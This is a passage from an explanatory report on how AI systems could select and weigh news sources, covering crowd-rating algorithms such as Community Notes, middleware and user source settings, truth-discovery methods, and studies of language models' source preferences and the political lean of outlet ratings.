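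Participants recognised only about 30% of the sites and overwhelmingly distrusted the rest. This distrust helps keep ratings low for obscure hoax sites, but it would also lower the rating of a good local paper that few people have heard of. The Icelandic archive of expert articles would probably do badly in a national survey for the same reason. Epstein and colleagues propose showing raters sample articles first, or having them judge articles without knowing the publisher.

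Giving two parties equal weight is also an approach suited to the American two-party system. In Iceland's referendum, voters divided over EU membership, and a panel balanced between left and right might still have leaned toward one side of that question.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), lets volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note publicly if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach known as bridging. X uses people's behaviour to work out who usually disagrees.

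Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm, which they built at Twitter when the feature still had that name. For each pair of a rater *u* and a note *n*, the program predicts a rating between 0 (unhelpful) and 1 (helpful):

**r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ**

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, fₙ, which raises the prediction if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The term iₙ is the note's own helpfulness after allowing for generous raters and political sympathy, and the program uses only this value to decide whether to show the note to the public.

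The program estimates viewpoints from the table of ratings, without being given labels for who is liberal or conservative. It searches for the values that predict the ratings most accurately, with a penalty for large values that is five times heavier for μ, iᵤ and iₙ than for the viewpoints. As a result, it uses viewpoints to explain as much of the ratings as it can before attributing any to a note's helpfulness.

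Suppose two notes each have ten ratings, eight from people with a viewpoint of +1 and two from people with a viewpoint of −1. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that μ is 0.3, that all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and that the program only has to find the two values for each note.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the +1 group | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the −1 group | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
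| Total "helpful" | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| Note's helpfulness, iₙ | 0.20 | 0.56 |

A simple vote would treat the notes alike, but raters' viewpoints explain nearly all of Note A's ratings. The predicted rating is 0.3 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1.0 for someone in the first group and 0.3 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for someone in the second, which matches how they voted. Note B's support came from both groups, so the program attributes it to the note itself. In the 2022 version, a note needed an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear publicly, so Note B would appear and Note A would wait for more ratings.

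The program then dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, as well as those whose own notes had scored poorly. This removed about half of the raters, and the program ran the calculation again with the rest.

Wojcik and colleagues also showed notes to samples of Twitter users. In the first main survey, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the previous rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. Twitter used that survey to choose the algorithm, however, so the 26% reduction in a later survey is a fairer estimate. In a small experiment by outside researchers, with 102 participants, crowdsourced and expert fact-checks both reduced confidence in misinformation (Vu and Saling, 2026, *Trust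 the crowd*).

### Using the same method to rate outlets

A developer could easily apply the equation to newspapers instead of notes. Raters would have to judge accuracy instead of helpfulness, and the developer could use the resulting score as a reliability weight without any cut-off at 0.40. Changes involving what the raters know would be harder.

A rater can read a whole note in a few seconds, but nobody can read a whole newspaper. If volunteers rated only the outlets they knew, as in Facebook's plan, fake news sites would get most of their ratings from their own readers. Raters would need to see randomly selected articles, preferably with the outlet's name removed, and the program would combine the scores for each outlet. It would also have to repeat the ratings regularly because a newspaper, unlike a note, can change owners or standards, as CNET did.

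The check on raters would also need replacing. For notes, it counts only ratings made before the outcome is public, so that nobody can pass by copying the majority. But the reputation of The New York Times is already widely known, so a rater could pass by repeating it, and someone with good reasons for disagreeing might be dropped.

The 2022 version also gave each person a single number for viewpoint, because Twitter had too little data to support more. In the United States, that number will probably reflect the left-right divide. For Icelandic outlets, the program might need one number for left and right and another for views on Europe, and enough local raters to estimate both.

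Even then, the score would measure agreement across political divisions rather than accuracy. If Republicans distrusted a newspaper that got its facts right, the program would attribute much of the newspaper's support to viewpoint and give it a mediocre score, while an uncontroversial sports site could score near the top. Hiding the names would reduce this problem, but a reader can often guess a newspaper's politics from the subjects it covers. Such a score would be most useful for finding outlets that both sides of a dispute accept. Those outlets could have helped the Icelandic voter asking about fishing grounds if they had also covered the EU's fisheries rules.

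## The view that users and deploying institutions should choose

Supporters of user choice doubt that everyone needs the same set of judgments about sources, which is what professional raters, developers, governments or volunteer communities would each produce. Readers could instead pick their own sources, a medical school could limit its AI assistant to journals, and a newspaper could let its chatbot read only its own archive. A bad choice would then affect only the people it covers, and nobody would have to decide for the whole country whether Fox News or The Guardian deserves trust.

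### The argument for middleware

The fullest version of this idea comes from debates about social media. In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", software and services that add "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". Each user would choose a middleware company to rank or filter what Facebook or Google shows. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Fukuyama argues that big corporations have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what to amplify or suppress. His example of middleware was NewsGuard, whose extension rates sites for people who choose to install it. The same ratings can therefore fit either this view or the view that professional raters should decide, depending on who turns them on.

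Few people want to assess hundreds of outlets themselves. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) suggests that future services might let users delegate this to an organization they already trust, such as The New York Times, Fox News or their local church. The paper is mainly about social media, but Hogg and colleagues think much of the argument applies to search engines and perhaps soon to AI agents. For an AI system, a middleware company could supply a list of sources or a set of reliability weights. The Icelandic voter might have tried one list from a university and another from a fishermen's association, and compared the AI's answers about fishing grounds.

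This would require the AI company's cooperation, and platforms have stopped cooperating before. Block Together, a service that let Twitter users share lists of accounts to block, stopped working after Twitter no longer allowed such lists to be exported. It is also unclear who would pay. Fukuyama concedes there may be too little demand, since NewsGuard seemed to be the only middleware that judged accuracy. He suggests that governments might have to make platforms share some of their advertising revenue.

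Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds and label posts, has tried something close to middleware. Hogg and colleagues call the early results mixed: volunteer labelling teams struggled with the number of requests, and some broke up over disagreements. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), a study of Bluesky's custom feeds, points to the cost of running servers and the privacy risk of giving many small developers access to users' data. That risk would probably be greater with chatbots, because people ask them about illnesses and debts.

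Even with a working market, most users would choose among ready-made options. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) notes that with middleware, someone else still defines the categories and thresholds. A person who subscribes to a list of "reliable news" accepts the list-maker's idea of reliability. Supporters can reply that the subscriber is free to unsubscribe.

### The settings that exist

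Several companies already let somebody other than themselves choose sources, though often that somebody is not the reader.

| Control | Who sets it | Who sees it | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Preferred Sources | The user | The user | No sites chosen | Favours chosen sites in Top Stories and labels their links in AI answers |
| Site list in ChatGPT's deep research | The user | The user | The public web and any uploaded files | Limits research to chosen sites or gives them more weight |
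| OpenAI's web search for developers | The developer of an app or service | The developer; users see citations | No domain filter | Allows or blocks up to 100 domains |
| Anthropic's web search for developers | The developer, within any limits set by its organisation | The developer and its administrators; users may see citations | No domain filter in the request | Allows or blocks domains, but not both at once |

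Google launched Preferred Sources in the United States and India in August 2025 and extended it worldwide that December, according to PPC Land's *Google's Preferred Sources goes global with doubled click rates*. It added the feature to AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, in May 2026. To choose a source, users have to open a settings menu, search for the site and tick a box.

The setting does less in AI answers than in Top Stories, Google's panel of news links. Google tells site owners that a chosen site is more likely to appear in Top Stories, but that its content "can be highlighted" with a badge in AI answers. Going by that wording, the preference changes how a link looks but may not change what the model reads. NewsGuard's extension for chatbots has the same limit.

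Some sources are hard to choose. Google accepts whole domains and subdomains as preferred sources but not a section such as example.com/blog, so someone who trusts a newspaper's reporters but not its opinion pages often has to take both. Google also warns that sites without regular updates may not be available, which could rule out a good archive. A publisher that has opted out of Google's AI features will not appear as a preferred source in those features, even for readers who chose it.

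ChatGPT's deep research mode, which spends longer on a question and writes a report, gives users more control. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a user can enter a list of sites and either restrict the search to them or let ChatGPT search the rest of the web too. With the second option, ChatGPT gives the listed sites more weight, although the user can't see how much. Users can also interrupt the research and change the sources. But OpenAI recommends ordinary search for quick facts, and the Icelandic voter would probably have used that. Einarsson and colleagues observed in July 2026 that few mainstream systems let users limit the domains for a query.

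Institutions that build their own services can enforce their choice of sources more strictly. OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, gives an example that restricts a question about a diabetes drug to five medical and government sites. Evrópuvefur's list of nearly a hundred domains would just fit within OpenAI's limit, and would work there as a filter rather than just a request to the model. Anthropic's *Server tools* says developers can also specify part of a site, so a school could allow a newspaper's news section but not its columns. An organisation can also set a list for all its developers, and Anthropic's *Web search tool* says they can narrow it but not widen it.

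These filters may not always work. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reports finding blocked domains among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. An allow-list also can't supply pages that the search tool can't reach. A ChatGPT user who asked for the BBC would probably not get it as long as the BBC refuses access and OpenAI respects that refusal.

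The people who use such a service may never learn that it has a filter. OpenAI requires developers to display citations as prominent links. It also lets them retrieve the full list of pages the model consulted, but its guide doesn't tell them to show users that list or the filter. A pupil could see five citations to government websites without knowing that the school had excluded everything else.

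### An experiment with source labels

People may ignore information about sources even when they have it. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this with a sample of American adults from the polling company YouGov. In the summer of 2020, the researchers randomly encouraged some of them to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put a green shield beside links to sites scoring 60 or more and a red one beside links to lower-scoring sites. The second survey had 3,337 participants, and the researchers had browsing records for 968 people. The extension worked for three to four weeks, until NewsGuard began charging for it on 1 July and the shields lost their colours for anyone who didn't pay.

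On average, participants encouraged to install the extension did not measurably reduce their visits to unreliable sites, and the score of the news they read hardly changed. Every estimated effect on reading was below 0.08 standard deviations, less than half of the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. The extension did not change people's trust in the media either, or their belief in false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

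Most participants had little room to improve. Before the experiment, their news scored an average of 87.6 out of 100, and more than 65% had visited no unreliable sites in the previous two to three weeks. Many probably saw few shields, because the typical participant spent only seconds a day on Google's results pages.

The result was different for the tenth of participants whose news had the lowest scores at the start. Their average score was 5.4% above its starting level while the shields worked and 8.6% above it in the two weeks afterwards. The larger rise after the colours had gone may mean that people had learned which sites to avoid. However, only about 97 of the 968 participants were in this tenth, divided between two groups, and the researchers made the comparison only after finding no overall effect. They call the evidence suggestive. They also found no significant effect on the reading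 of older people, Republicans or people with weak digital skills, the groups they thought more likely to see unreliable news.

A source filter in an AI system could have a much larger effect than these shields, because a filter applies to every answer once somebody has set it, whereas the shields left people to decide at every link. The larger effect strengthens the case for user control if people choose well, but makes their mistakes more serious if they don't.

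### Whether people will use the choice

Most people probably won't change the settings. In a study by Aslett and colleagues, only about 1% of the people who weren't encouraged to install NewsGuard's extension were already using it, even though it was free until July 2020. Google announced in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that people had selected more than 345,000 different sites as preferred sources, but that is the number of sites, not the number of people who selected them. Users also have little reason to look for a source setting if, as Yang found, the outlets an answer cites barely affect their satisfaction with it.

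Institutions can choose for people who never change their settings. By the time Aslett and colleagues published, more than 750 libraries offered NewsGuard's extension to their patrons for free. This makes source ratings easier to get, but if a library turns them on for everyone, the librarian is choosing for the reader.

A better reply is that people can contest a default they can see. Einarsson and colleagues published Evrópuvefur's full prompt, so anyone in Iceland could notice that RÚV was missing from its list and ask why. Only a few people need to read the list for everyone to benefit from the correction. A critic with access to the settings could also run the same question with a different list and publish both answers, which is more persuasive than a general complaint about bias.

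That defence works only if the operator publishes the default. It also doesn't help much with the most common default, which is no filter. Without a filter, the search company's ranking and the model's learned preferences determine which sources the system relies on, and an ordinary user can't inspect either. User control therefore leaves the developer's choices in place for most people, unless the developer also explains them.

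### Choosing sources that flatter

People who do use the settings may choose outlets that agree with them. Hogg and colleagues accept that middleware could strengthen confirmation bias and echo chambers, and they imagine a feed for QAnon, the American conspiracy movement. They add that opt-in fact-checks may not reach people who distrust fact-checkers. Fukuyama's *The Future of Platform Power* (2021) replies to critics who thought middleware would not stem toxic content and might intensify it.

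Fukuyama answers that he wants to reduce the platforms' power, not to create a new power that would rid politics of falsehoods. "We don't think that kind of power is safe for anyone to deploy," he told Stanford HAI. On this view, some people will always read nonsense and a free country has to allow it, but the danger is a company that can show everyone the same nonsense, or hide the same facts from everyone, at once. People have also long been free to read only one newspaper, and nobody proposes requiring them to buy another with different politics.

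Some evidence suggests that people want variety. Google's *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* reports that more than half of early testers chose four or more sources. But four newspapers can share one political outlook, and people who volunteer to test a search feature are unlikely to be typical. Google also continues to show other sites, which limits the harm from a narrow selection, whereas deep research with web search turned off lacks this safeguard.

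A narrow selection of sources is also harder to notice in an AI answer than in a newspaper. Telegraph readers know whose paper they are reading, but a report that ChatGPT writes from three campaign websites can look like a balanced summary, especially to someone who receives it from a friend and never saw the settings. A line at the top saying that the user had limited the sources would partly solve this and take the developer almost no effort.

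### When a ministry draws up the list

Einarsson and colleagues argue that an approved list of sources makes an AI service's answers more reliable but concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains the list, which is awkward for a public institution. Any government list creates a conflict of interest. The conflict is mild if a health ministry limits a vaccine service to medical journals and official guidance, but serious if a fisheries ministry chooses which newspapers its service uses to answer questions about the ministry's own quotas.

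Defenders can reply that public bodies have always selected sources. Librarians choose which books to buy, and teachers set reading lists. A ministry's list also governs only the ministry's own service, unlike China's list of approved outlets, and people who dislike it can ask another chatbot. This last point holds for someone curious about cod quotas, but it is weaker for someone applying for a fishing licence because, as Einarsson and colleagues point out, citizens often have little choice but to use a public service.

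Einarsson and colleagues prefer lighter measures to an approved list. The service could show readers where its information comes from and why it used those sources. Independent experts could label the sources, so that the institution giving the answers does not also grade the evidence. Or readers could set their own limits before asking, in which case the ministry would supply only the starting list. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested these measures, and they propose studying whether such controls change how much people trust an answer and how often they check it.

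## The view that systems should weigh evidence, not outlets

The proposals so far all rely on somebody to judge outlets before a user asks a question. Supporters of this last view think outlets are the wrong thing to judge, because good newspapers publish errors and poor sites sometimes get a story right. A capable AI system could instead examine the claim, the document it appears in and whether other pages support it. The system would no longer mark down a New York Times report on volcanoes because of the paper's campaign stories, and it would give a fair chance to a new local site that no rater had reviewed.

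Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, object that reputation doesn't help with obscure sources and doesn't necessarily match reliability. Some bad answers are also recognizable without a rating. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, note that in 2024 Google's AI Overviews recommended eating rocks, which Google blamed on low-quality sources. A supporter of this view would say that the system should have rejected the advice whoever published it. The view is also politically attractive because, without a rater, a senator would have no ratings company to pressure.

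But some claims rest only on the outlet's word. If one newspaper reports, citing an unnamed official, that a minister is about to resign, there is no other page yet to check the report against, and a reader can judge it only by how often the paper has been right before. Most systems built on this view therefore still keep a score for each source, but they calculate it from the source's claims and ignore matters such as its ownership or corrections policy.

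### Estimating reliability and truth together

Truth discovery is a family of algorithms that do this calculation. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the general principle that a source that often provides true information gets a high reliability, and a claim that reliable sources support is more likely to be accepted as true. Because judging claims and judging sources depend on each other, the algorithm starts with a guess, such as that every source is right 80% of the time. It then alternates between the two until the estimates stabilize.

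In the survey's example, three sources give birthplaces for six politicians. Two put Barack Obama's in Kenya and one puts it in Hawaii, so a majority vote picks Kenya. Truth discovery can pick Hawaii because the source that lists it has a better record on the other five politicians.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, set out a simple version of the iteration. For a yes-or-no question, with *r* as the estimated probability that a site is right, it comes to this:

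**Y = (r of each site saying yes, multiplied together) × (1 − r of each site saying no, multiplied together)**

**N = (r of each site saying no, multiplied together) × (1 − r of each site saying yes, multiplied together)**

**P(yes) = Y ÷ (Y + N)**

**new r of a site = average probability of the claims it makes**

Y is the chance of seeing this pattern of answers if the truth is yes, and N is the chance of seeing it if the truth is no.

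Suppose three Icelandic sites each start with an *r* of 0.8. Site A says that the cod catch fell last year and that the fisheries minister attended a meeting in Brussels. Site B denies both claims. Site C denies that the minister attended and doesn't mention the catch.

On the catch, Y and N are both 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the probability that it fell is 0.50. On the minister, Y is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 and N is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, so the probability that A's claim is true is 0.20. A's reliability falls to 0.35, the average of 0.50 and 0.20. B's rises to 0.65, above A's, and C's stays at 0.80.

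In the second round, Y for the catch is 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225 and N is 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225, so the probability that the catch fell drops to 0.22. A simple vote on the catch would have been a tie. The algorithm breaks it without any new evidence about the catch, because A lost credibility over the minister. By the third round the probability is 0.03, which is far more certainty than five claims from three websites can justify.

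Now suppose that two more sites, D and E, copy both of A's claims.

| Estimate | Three sites, round 1 | Three sites, round 2 | With two copies, round 1 | With two copies, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The catch fell | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |
| The minister attended | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.80 | over 0.99 |
| Reliability of A | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.87 | over 0.99 |
| Reliability of B | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.13 | under 0.01 |
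| Reliability of C | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.20 | under 0.01 |

Both results reverse because the formulas count D and E as two more independent sources. C, which had the best score of the three original sites, ends up with a score near zero, and the algorithm would now rate it as untrustworthy on every other subject too.

One remedy is to count only part of a copier's vote. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) describes a method that estimates the probability that each pair of sites is dependent and multiplies the later site's vote by 1 − *c* × that probability, where *c* is the chance that a copier copied a given claim. If the probability is 1 and *c* is 0.8, D gets 0.2 of a vote. E gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because it matches both A and D. Together, A, D and E have 1.24 votes instead of 3. With those fractions as exponents in the formulas, the probability that the catch fell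 is 0.58 after the first round and 0.33 after the second, so the algorithm returns to its original answer.

Identifying the copiers is the hard part. Li and colleagues explain that algorithms look for shared mistakes, since independent sites seldom make the same ones. This doesn't work when sites copy from a good source, and the algorithm also has to determine which answers are mistakes before it can count them. Two shared claims, as in the example, would be far too few to detect copying. Propaganda networks exploit this weakness by publishing the same story on many sites.

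Waguih and Berti-Équille compared 12 of these algorithms and found that none was the most accurate in every setting. Nearly all of them assume that each question has exactly one true answer. That assumption works for a question about the size of last year's catch, but not for whether Iceland would lose control of its fishing grounds. The answer to that depended partly on talks that had not taken place, so agreement among websites could not settle it.

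### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong and colleagues, all at Google, applied the idea to the web in 2015. Sixteen programs had extracted 2.8 billion facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from more than two billion pages. The researchers estimated how often each page and site was right and called the result Knowledge-Based Trust. They proposed using it alongside PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's importance.

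PageRank and the trust scores were almost unrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. The researchers also checked by hand 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5, so the method could find accurate sites that few others linked to. A small Icelandic fisheries archive, for example, might benefit from such a measure.

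However, the method scored only about 119 million pages, less than 6% of those in the data, and 5.6 million of 26 million websites. A page needed at least five facts that the programs could extract, which excludes most commentary and much reporting. Some sites scored well for trivia, such as a Hindi film site that correctly gave the language of its films as Hindi. Because the extraction programs made far more errors than the websites did, much of the paper's mathematics is meant to avoid blaming sites for the programs' errors. An AI system could likewise misread a newspaper and wrongly judge it unreliable.

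The method worked better when the researchers used Freebase, a large database of facts, to set each source's starting reliability instead of giving every source 0.8. In the main version, the average error fell from 0.105 to 0.054. This probably overstates the improvement, because they also used Freebase to score the results. But Li and colleagues also warn that equal starting weights make the outcome depend on the majority. To avoid equal weights, someone has to choose the reference used to set them.

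### Checking sources against each other, and against feedback

Language models have removed one obstacle by reading claims that don't fit into a table of facts. Hwang and colleagues' system uses each source separately to answer a question, groups answers that mean the same thing, and takes a vote weighted by reliability. It estimates reliability beforehand by repeating the cycle of voting and scoring on a set of test questions. In one test, two sources gave November 2018 as the start of season 8 of the television series *Shameless*, and a third gave November 2017. The system had estimated the first two sources' reliability at 0.26 and 0.32 and the third's at 0.89, so it chose 2017, which was correct.

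The researchers also tried the method on two real politicians. They took claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged, and had a model check each one against the top 20 results from Google News. The system estimated that one politician was right 17.5% of the time and the other 53.9%. By PolitiFact's verdicts, the figures were 16.5% and 60.6%. The estimates are close, but the news results may well have included fact-checks of the same claims. The system also weighed only evidence that Google's ranking had already selected.

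A system can also learn from whether its answers turn out to be right. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws on several data collections, whose independent owners keep control of their own documents. Each collection starts with a reliability score of 10. After every answer, the system estimates how much each retrieved document contributed, then adds that amount to the collection's score if the answer was correct or subtracts it if the answer was wrong. A collection whose document contributed 0.4 to a correct answer would rise to 10.4, and if a document then contributed 0.6 to a wrong answer, the score would fall to 9.8. The system uses these scores, along with relevance, to rerank documents.

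Lu and colleagues tested it with six collections of Wikipedia documents, in which they had replaced anywhere from none to all of the correct answers with random words. They measured accuracy after 500 practice questions.

| Model and test | Ordinary RAG, damaged documents | With feedback scores | Ordinary RAG, clean documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, every collection covers all the questions | 30.6% | 42.7% | 44.2% |
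| Llama 8B, every collection covers all the questions | 37.4% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3B, each collection covers only some | 28.7% | 30.6% | 44.2% |
| Llama 8B, each collection covers only some | 34.4% | 37.4% | 49.0% |

The gains are large when every collection has relevant material on every question. In that case, the clean collection's share of the documents used rose from about 40% to more than 80%. The gains nearly disappear when each collection covers only part of the subject, because the system then favors a reliable collection that may not contain the answer. The real web looks more like the second case, since a newspaper with excellent politics coverage may have no articles about cod.

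The system records the scores on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter, so that an administrator can't secretly change them. Each update costs one to three cents. This protects the record of the feedback but doesn't ensure that the feedback is accurate. The test questions had known answers, whereas the Icelandic voter asked about fishing grounds because he or she didn't know the answer. Feedback from such users would partly measure whether they liked what they read, so an accurate source could lose points for reporting an unwelcome fact.

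### Grading the page

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge each cited page without first rating the outlet. They put 100 questions to 12 AI and search systems and graded each of the 3,996 pages returned from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality, which concern the content, count for more than the other five: freshness, accountable ownership, an identifiable author, the authority of the domain, and a clear layout. GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4. Google's ordinary search came seventh with 79.9.

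The grades still depend partly on the outlet. Ownership, author and domain authority make up nearly a third of the score, and a page gets full marks for accuracy only if it cites primary sources such as governments, universities or scientific work. In the Icelandic case, the European Commission's page would gain points because the Commission published it, while a campaigner's blog would lose points however accurate it was.

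A language model did the grading, using instructions the researchers had tuned on 45 pages that two graduate students marked by hand. Its scores differed from the students' by about 0.4 points on accuracy and 0.9 on freshness. A search tool from Gensee AI, a company affiliated with one of the researchers, came third with 81.8, only 3.5 points ahead of the last system. GPT-5's lead is probably real, but the order of the others could easily change with a different grader.

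The study offers some support for the idea that a capable model can make up for poor search results. When a DeepSeek model used the lowest-ranked search tool, its pages scored 70.1 without step-by-step reasoning and 75.8 with it. In one shopping query that the researchers examined closely, the reasoning version identified some user requirements the results had missed and searched again. With the better search tool, however, reasoning lowered the score slightly.

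### Models as raters of outlets

If a model is to weigh evidence for itself, how it already rates news outlets matters. Yang and Menczer first posted an audit of such ratings in 2023 and revised it in 2025 to cover nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They gave each model only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked it to score each site's credibility from 0 to 1. The models could decline to rate unfamiliar sites. The researchers compared the scores with a combined set of expert ratings drawn partly from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes.

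On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models agreed closely with one another (average correlation 0.79). Their average correlation with the experts was only 0.50. Larger models declined to rate sites more often, especially less popular ones, and smaller models made clear errors more often. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for aldf.org, the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Seven favoured left-leaning sites relative to the experts' scores, although any political bias in those scores would affect this result.

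Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree closely because they learned from the same descriptions of these sites in their training data. If so, the nine models may provide little more evidence than the one site and eight copies in the worked example. Taking the majority view of several companies' models would then add much less than it seems to.

A model's answers about a source may also differ from how it uses that source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested both in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They took fictional people, buildings and events from an existing dataset, so that the models could not already know the facts, and altered the details to create 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed on one point, such as a date of birth. They attributed the tables to made-up government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media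 users, and measured how the attribution changed the model's choice.

The models consistently favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. This is often sensible, especially in this study, because the researchers matched each agency to the subject. A civil registry should be a more reliable source for a date of birth than a newspaper. So the result doesn't show that a model would favour a fisheries ministry over a newspaper investigating that ministry.

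When the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model switched to preferring it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Identical tables from two different users had a similar effect. But when the researchers put both users' names above a single table, the shift was only 6 points. The models were responding to repeated text much more than to the number of people who supported the claim, which is a cruder error than the one the truth discovery formulas make. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79% and kept most of the original preferences.

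The closest newer study, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026), uses real outlets. It showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, labelled with different outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would have had no reason to favour either name. The larger models strongly favoured certain outlets, and largely the same ones. On real articles from AllSides, too, the source's name often mattered more than the content, and instructions to ignore the name had little effect.

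Khan and colleagues also found reasonable behaviour. When models chose research papers for a seminar, they picked the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Other preferences were harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name but 53% under its X handle, apparently because it didn't recognise the handle.

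In both studies, models' stated preferences sometimes contradicted their choices. Schuster and colleagues found a significant reversal in 38 of 195 comparisons. An audit like Yang and Menczer's is therefore useful for learning what models have absorbed about outlets, but it may not reliably predict which pages they will rely on in an answer.

All these tests used models well behind today's best, and Schuster and colleagues did not allow step-by-step reasoning. A stronger system might notice that two tables are identical, or look for the original record. This has not been tested, though Yang and Menczer found that larger models did not reliably give more accurate ratings than smaller ones.

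### The choice moves into training

Schuster and colleagues think that models learn their source preferences from human judgments in the training data. If so, a system that weighs evidence for itself still starts with source preferences that other people have influenced. The developer selects the training data, publishers keep material out of it by blocking crawlers, and China's 5% rule excludes whole sources.

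Later training also affects which sources a model prefers. Khan and colleagues compared two models built from the same version of Meta's Llama, one with Meta's usual training to follow instructions and the other trained on the output of a DeepSeek model. Their source preferences differed markedly, though this could have happened without anyone intending it. Deliberate correction also requires someone to decide which preferences a model should have. The training that reduced repetition effects was designed to keep the models' existing preferences, and Schuster and colleagues say that no perfect ranking of sources exists for models to follow.

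Supporters can answer that people also learn whom to trust from their upbringing and reading, and we still ask them to judge evidence. An AI system can at least show the passage behind each claim, so a reader can check the text of an EU regulation without deciding whether to trust the EU. This works best when a primary document exists and the reader has time to open it. In other cases, the system's learned preferences help determine which passage the reader sees. Unlike Evrópuvefur's list of preferred domains, these preferences are not written down where critics could read them.

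## Do source ratings measure reliability or political leaning?

On average, right-leaning American news outlets get lower reliability scores than left-leaning ones. Critics say the raters are marking down conservative views, while the raters say those outlets publish more false or careless stories. Either explanation would account for the gap, so the gap alone can't settle the dispute. If the critics are right, a developer who ranks sources by these scores is also ranking them by politics, perhaps without knowing it.

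### How far the schemes agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 sites and found that they ranked outlets in a broadly similar order, with correlations between pairs of sets from 0.32 to 0.86. We would expect less agreement between organisations if raters mostly recorded their own opinions.

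The table shows some of the scores on a common scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The fact-checkers are from Pennycook and Rand's study, Iffy is an index of unreliable sites, and the combined score is a statistical summary by Lin and colleagues. The combined score leaves out NewsGuard, which doesn't let others publish summaries that include its ratings.

| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Listed by Iffy as unreliable | Combined score |
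|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | No | 0.90 |
| The New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | No | 0.86 |
| Common Dreams (left-wing) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | No | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | Yes | 0.53 |
| Raw Story (left-wing) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 | No | 0.46 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | Yes | 0.30 |
| Newsmax | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | Yes | 0.29 |

The fact-checkers rated Common Dreams and Raw Story below Breitbart, which doesn't fit a simple preference for the left. But Iffy lists all three right-leaning outlets in the table and neither left-wing site. Common Dreams scores well on one scheme and almost as badly as possible on another. The full set of sites ranges from Reuters to Natural News, which publishes health hoaxes, and raters can agree on such easy cases while disagreeing about contested outlets.

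The schemes also differ in severity. A cut-off of 0.60 would exclude 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those Ad Fontes rated, partly because low-quality sites made up a much larger share of the fact-checkers' list.

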